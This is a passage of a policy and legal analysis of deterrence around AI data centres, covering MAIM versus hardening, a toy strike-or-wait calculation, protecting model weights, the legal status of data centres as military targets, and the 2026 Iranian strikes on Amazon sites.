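Mazarr proposes the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. They would also disperse, conceal, defend and harden their AI sites so that a first strike would achieve little. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because nuclear peace depended on each side having enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

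The disagreement is partly about which Cold War comparison fits. A hardened missile silo can calm a crisis because its owner can wait to see whether an alarm is false and still retaliate if it isn't. A missile shield can make a crisis worse if it lets its owner attack without fearing retaliation. A site running models for a country's defence is perhaps more like a silo. A site training a model that could give its owner permanent dominance is more like a shield, because protecting it makes it harder for rivals to stop a project that threatens them.

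A rough calculation shows how hardening could help or hurt. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a site is part of a bid for dominance. Being dominated would cost the rival 100 units, and striking would cost it 10. A strike would stop the bid half the time if the site is soft and a fifth of the time if it is hardened. If the rival waits a year, it will know for certain whether the bid is real and can still strike. For a soft site:

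- value of striking now: 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 5
- value of waiting: 0.3 × (0.5 × 100 − 10) = 12

| State of the site | Strike now | Wait a year | Better choice for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft now and next year | 5 | 12 | Wait |
| Already hardened | −4 | 3 | Wait |
| Soft now, hardened next year | 5 | 3 | Strike now |

With these invented numbers, hardening is dangerous while it is under way, because the rival may never again have as good a chance to attack. The commentator who defended MAIM similarly suggests that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre to stop another state from building it. Governments that want hardened sites should therefore start before their rivals think the sites are decisive.

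The result changes if the bid could succeed within the year, because the rival would then gain nothing by waiting. It would attack a poorly protected site but not a hardened one. Hardening would therefore prevent the strike, but it might also let one state dominate the other.

Mazarr avoids that problem by arguing that superintelligence will arrive through many gradual, uneven steps, so no single moment offers total dominance. If he is wrong, his promises of restraint might not last. His plan also calls for hiding AI sites while learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries hid their sites successfully, each would have more to fear because it would know less about the other's.

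*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says data centres can be the size of small cities, which makes them difficult to hide and extremely costly to protect from military attack. It adds that military computing may be spread across neutral countries. Spreading it out could make it harder to destroy but also give an enemy a reason to attack more countries.

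### Protecting weights without hardening sites

A state can protect model weights from theft while leaving the building vulnerable to attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes dividing a site into separate compartments and using devices that let data flow in only one direction. These measures could stop a spy from copying the weights but would not protect the site from a missile. A concrete bunker might, but an employee could still carry the weights out on a drive.

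Hendrycks and his co-authors want weights secured against terrorists and other rogue actors, but they don't want training sites fully hardened against states. These positions are consistent because destroying a cluster delays one project, whereas stolen weights can spread dangerous abilities to people who wouldn't be deterred by threats of sabotage.

It is harder to judge whether protecting weights from another state makes a crisis safer. Protection makes theft less tempting, because an attempt would probably fail. But it may also make an attack more likely, because a state that can steal a rival's best model may feel less need to bomb the site that trained it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

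Leaving weights exposed is a poor way to reassure rivals, because a government can't easily let in foreign spies while keeping out criminals. It would be better to protect the weights strictly and reassure rivals another way, for example by letting inspectors count a site's chips without allowing them to copy the model.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

In an armed conflict, the law treats a data centre as either a civilian object, which nobody may deliberately attack, or a military objective. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data centre is a military objective only if it passes both parts of a test:

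1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but it also binds them as customary law. A data centre that meets the definition usually does so through its "use", meaning what it does now, or its "purpose", meaning what it will do. Running targeting software for an army would count, but a company's contract with the army wouldn't be enough, because the particular building has to serve the military. The Intercept (2026) suggested that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories because technology companies work with the Pentagon, but that is broader than the definition allows.

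Past training doesn't make a cluster a military objective either. If the army now runs the model elsewhere, attacking the cluster that trained it would not interrupt the army's operations. A cluster training the army's next model could qualify. An ordinary commercial run is much more doubtful, even if officials might someday buy the resulting model, because the expected military advantage must be more than speculative.

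According to Just Security, when several sites hold backups of the same military data, striking one can still bring a definite advantage, but a smaller one. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so continuity planning could make some strikes harder to justify.

Lawyers disagree about how to assess proportionality when the military and civilians share a building. Suppose the military uses 5% of the servers and hospitals use the rest. On the American and Israeli view, the whole building is a military objective, so an attacker need not count damage to the hospitals' servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count that damage and consider a more limited method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone. Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths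 among patients but need not count inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working for a day.

Governments also have a duty to protect civilians under their control where feasible, for instance by keeping military computing in separate buildings. South Korea set up a dedicated defence data centre, and North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. At a shared site such as Colossus 2, military work for one user could put the other two at risk.

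### How lawyers have judged the 2026 strikes

Lawyers had little precedent for Iran's strikes on Amazon, which are believed to be the first direct military attack on a large American cloud provider (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is more cautious. It treats military use of the sites as a serious legal question but finds that public evidence does not show the strikes were lawful.

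Just Security reaches no final conclusion, because nobody outside the governments and Amazon knows what the buildings were running. It notes that American rules generally keep government data inside the United States or on military property. The American military might still have used nearby servers to run AI quickly, and other armed forces might have stored data there.

Iran's claim that it struck the sites to find out what they did for its enemies is particularly hard to defend, because an attacker has to establish what a site does before striking it. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the site as civilian. The strikes look unlawful on the public evidence, though secret evidence of military use could change that.

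American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to the digital rights group SMEX. The same test applies to those sites. A link to the Guard would be relevant, but the result would still depend on how Iranian forces used the building.

These rules fit MAIM poorly. A strike outside an existing war would also be subject to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Hendrycks and Khoja say states could regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and they expect norms to adapt. For now, an attacking state would have difficulty showing that a commercial training run was an armed attack, or even that the site was a military objective.

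### What designation would change

Whether a data centre is legally a military objective depends on its contribution to military action. Designating it as critical infrastructure would not make it a military objective or protect it from becoming one. A small, undesignated server room can therefore be a lawful target, while a hospital's AI service can be essential to the country and still be civilian.

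If a government designates a site and publicly says that hospitals depend on it, an enemy could less easily claim that it couldn't foresee harm to patients. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to publicize the civilian nature of their facilities for a similar reason. It also points to UN norms against cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure serving the public. These norms are not binding, and a site that only trains models would have trouble claiming their protection.

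An enemy that ignores the law might use the same information to choose a target. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that the attacks on Amazon fitted Iran's aims of hurting America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences. An attacker with such aims wants disruption, so an official statement that millions of people depend on a building could make that building a more attractive target.

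Designating the largest training sites would probably reveal very little, since researchers already map them from satellite images. Iranian news agencies compiled a list of "enemy technology infrastructure" without an official register. Secrecy matters more for an ordinary-looking inference site that serves hospitals or the military. Where this is true, a government could publicly say that such services are critical and civilian but keep the sites' addresses confidential.

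Designating a training site as critical infrastructure might also raise the stakes of limited sabotage. If American leaders threaten severe retaliation for attacks on such infrastructure, the designation could discourage a rival from disrupting the site. It could also make it harder for both governments to treat a minor cyberattack as a warning.
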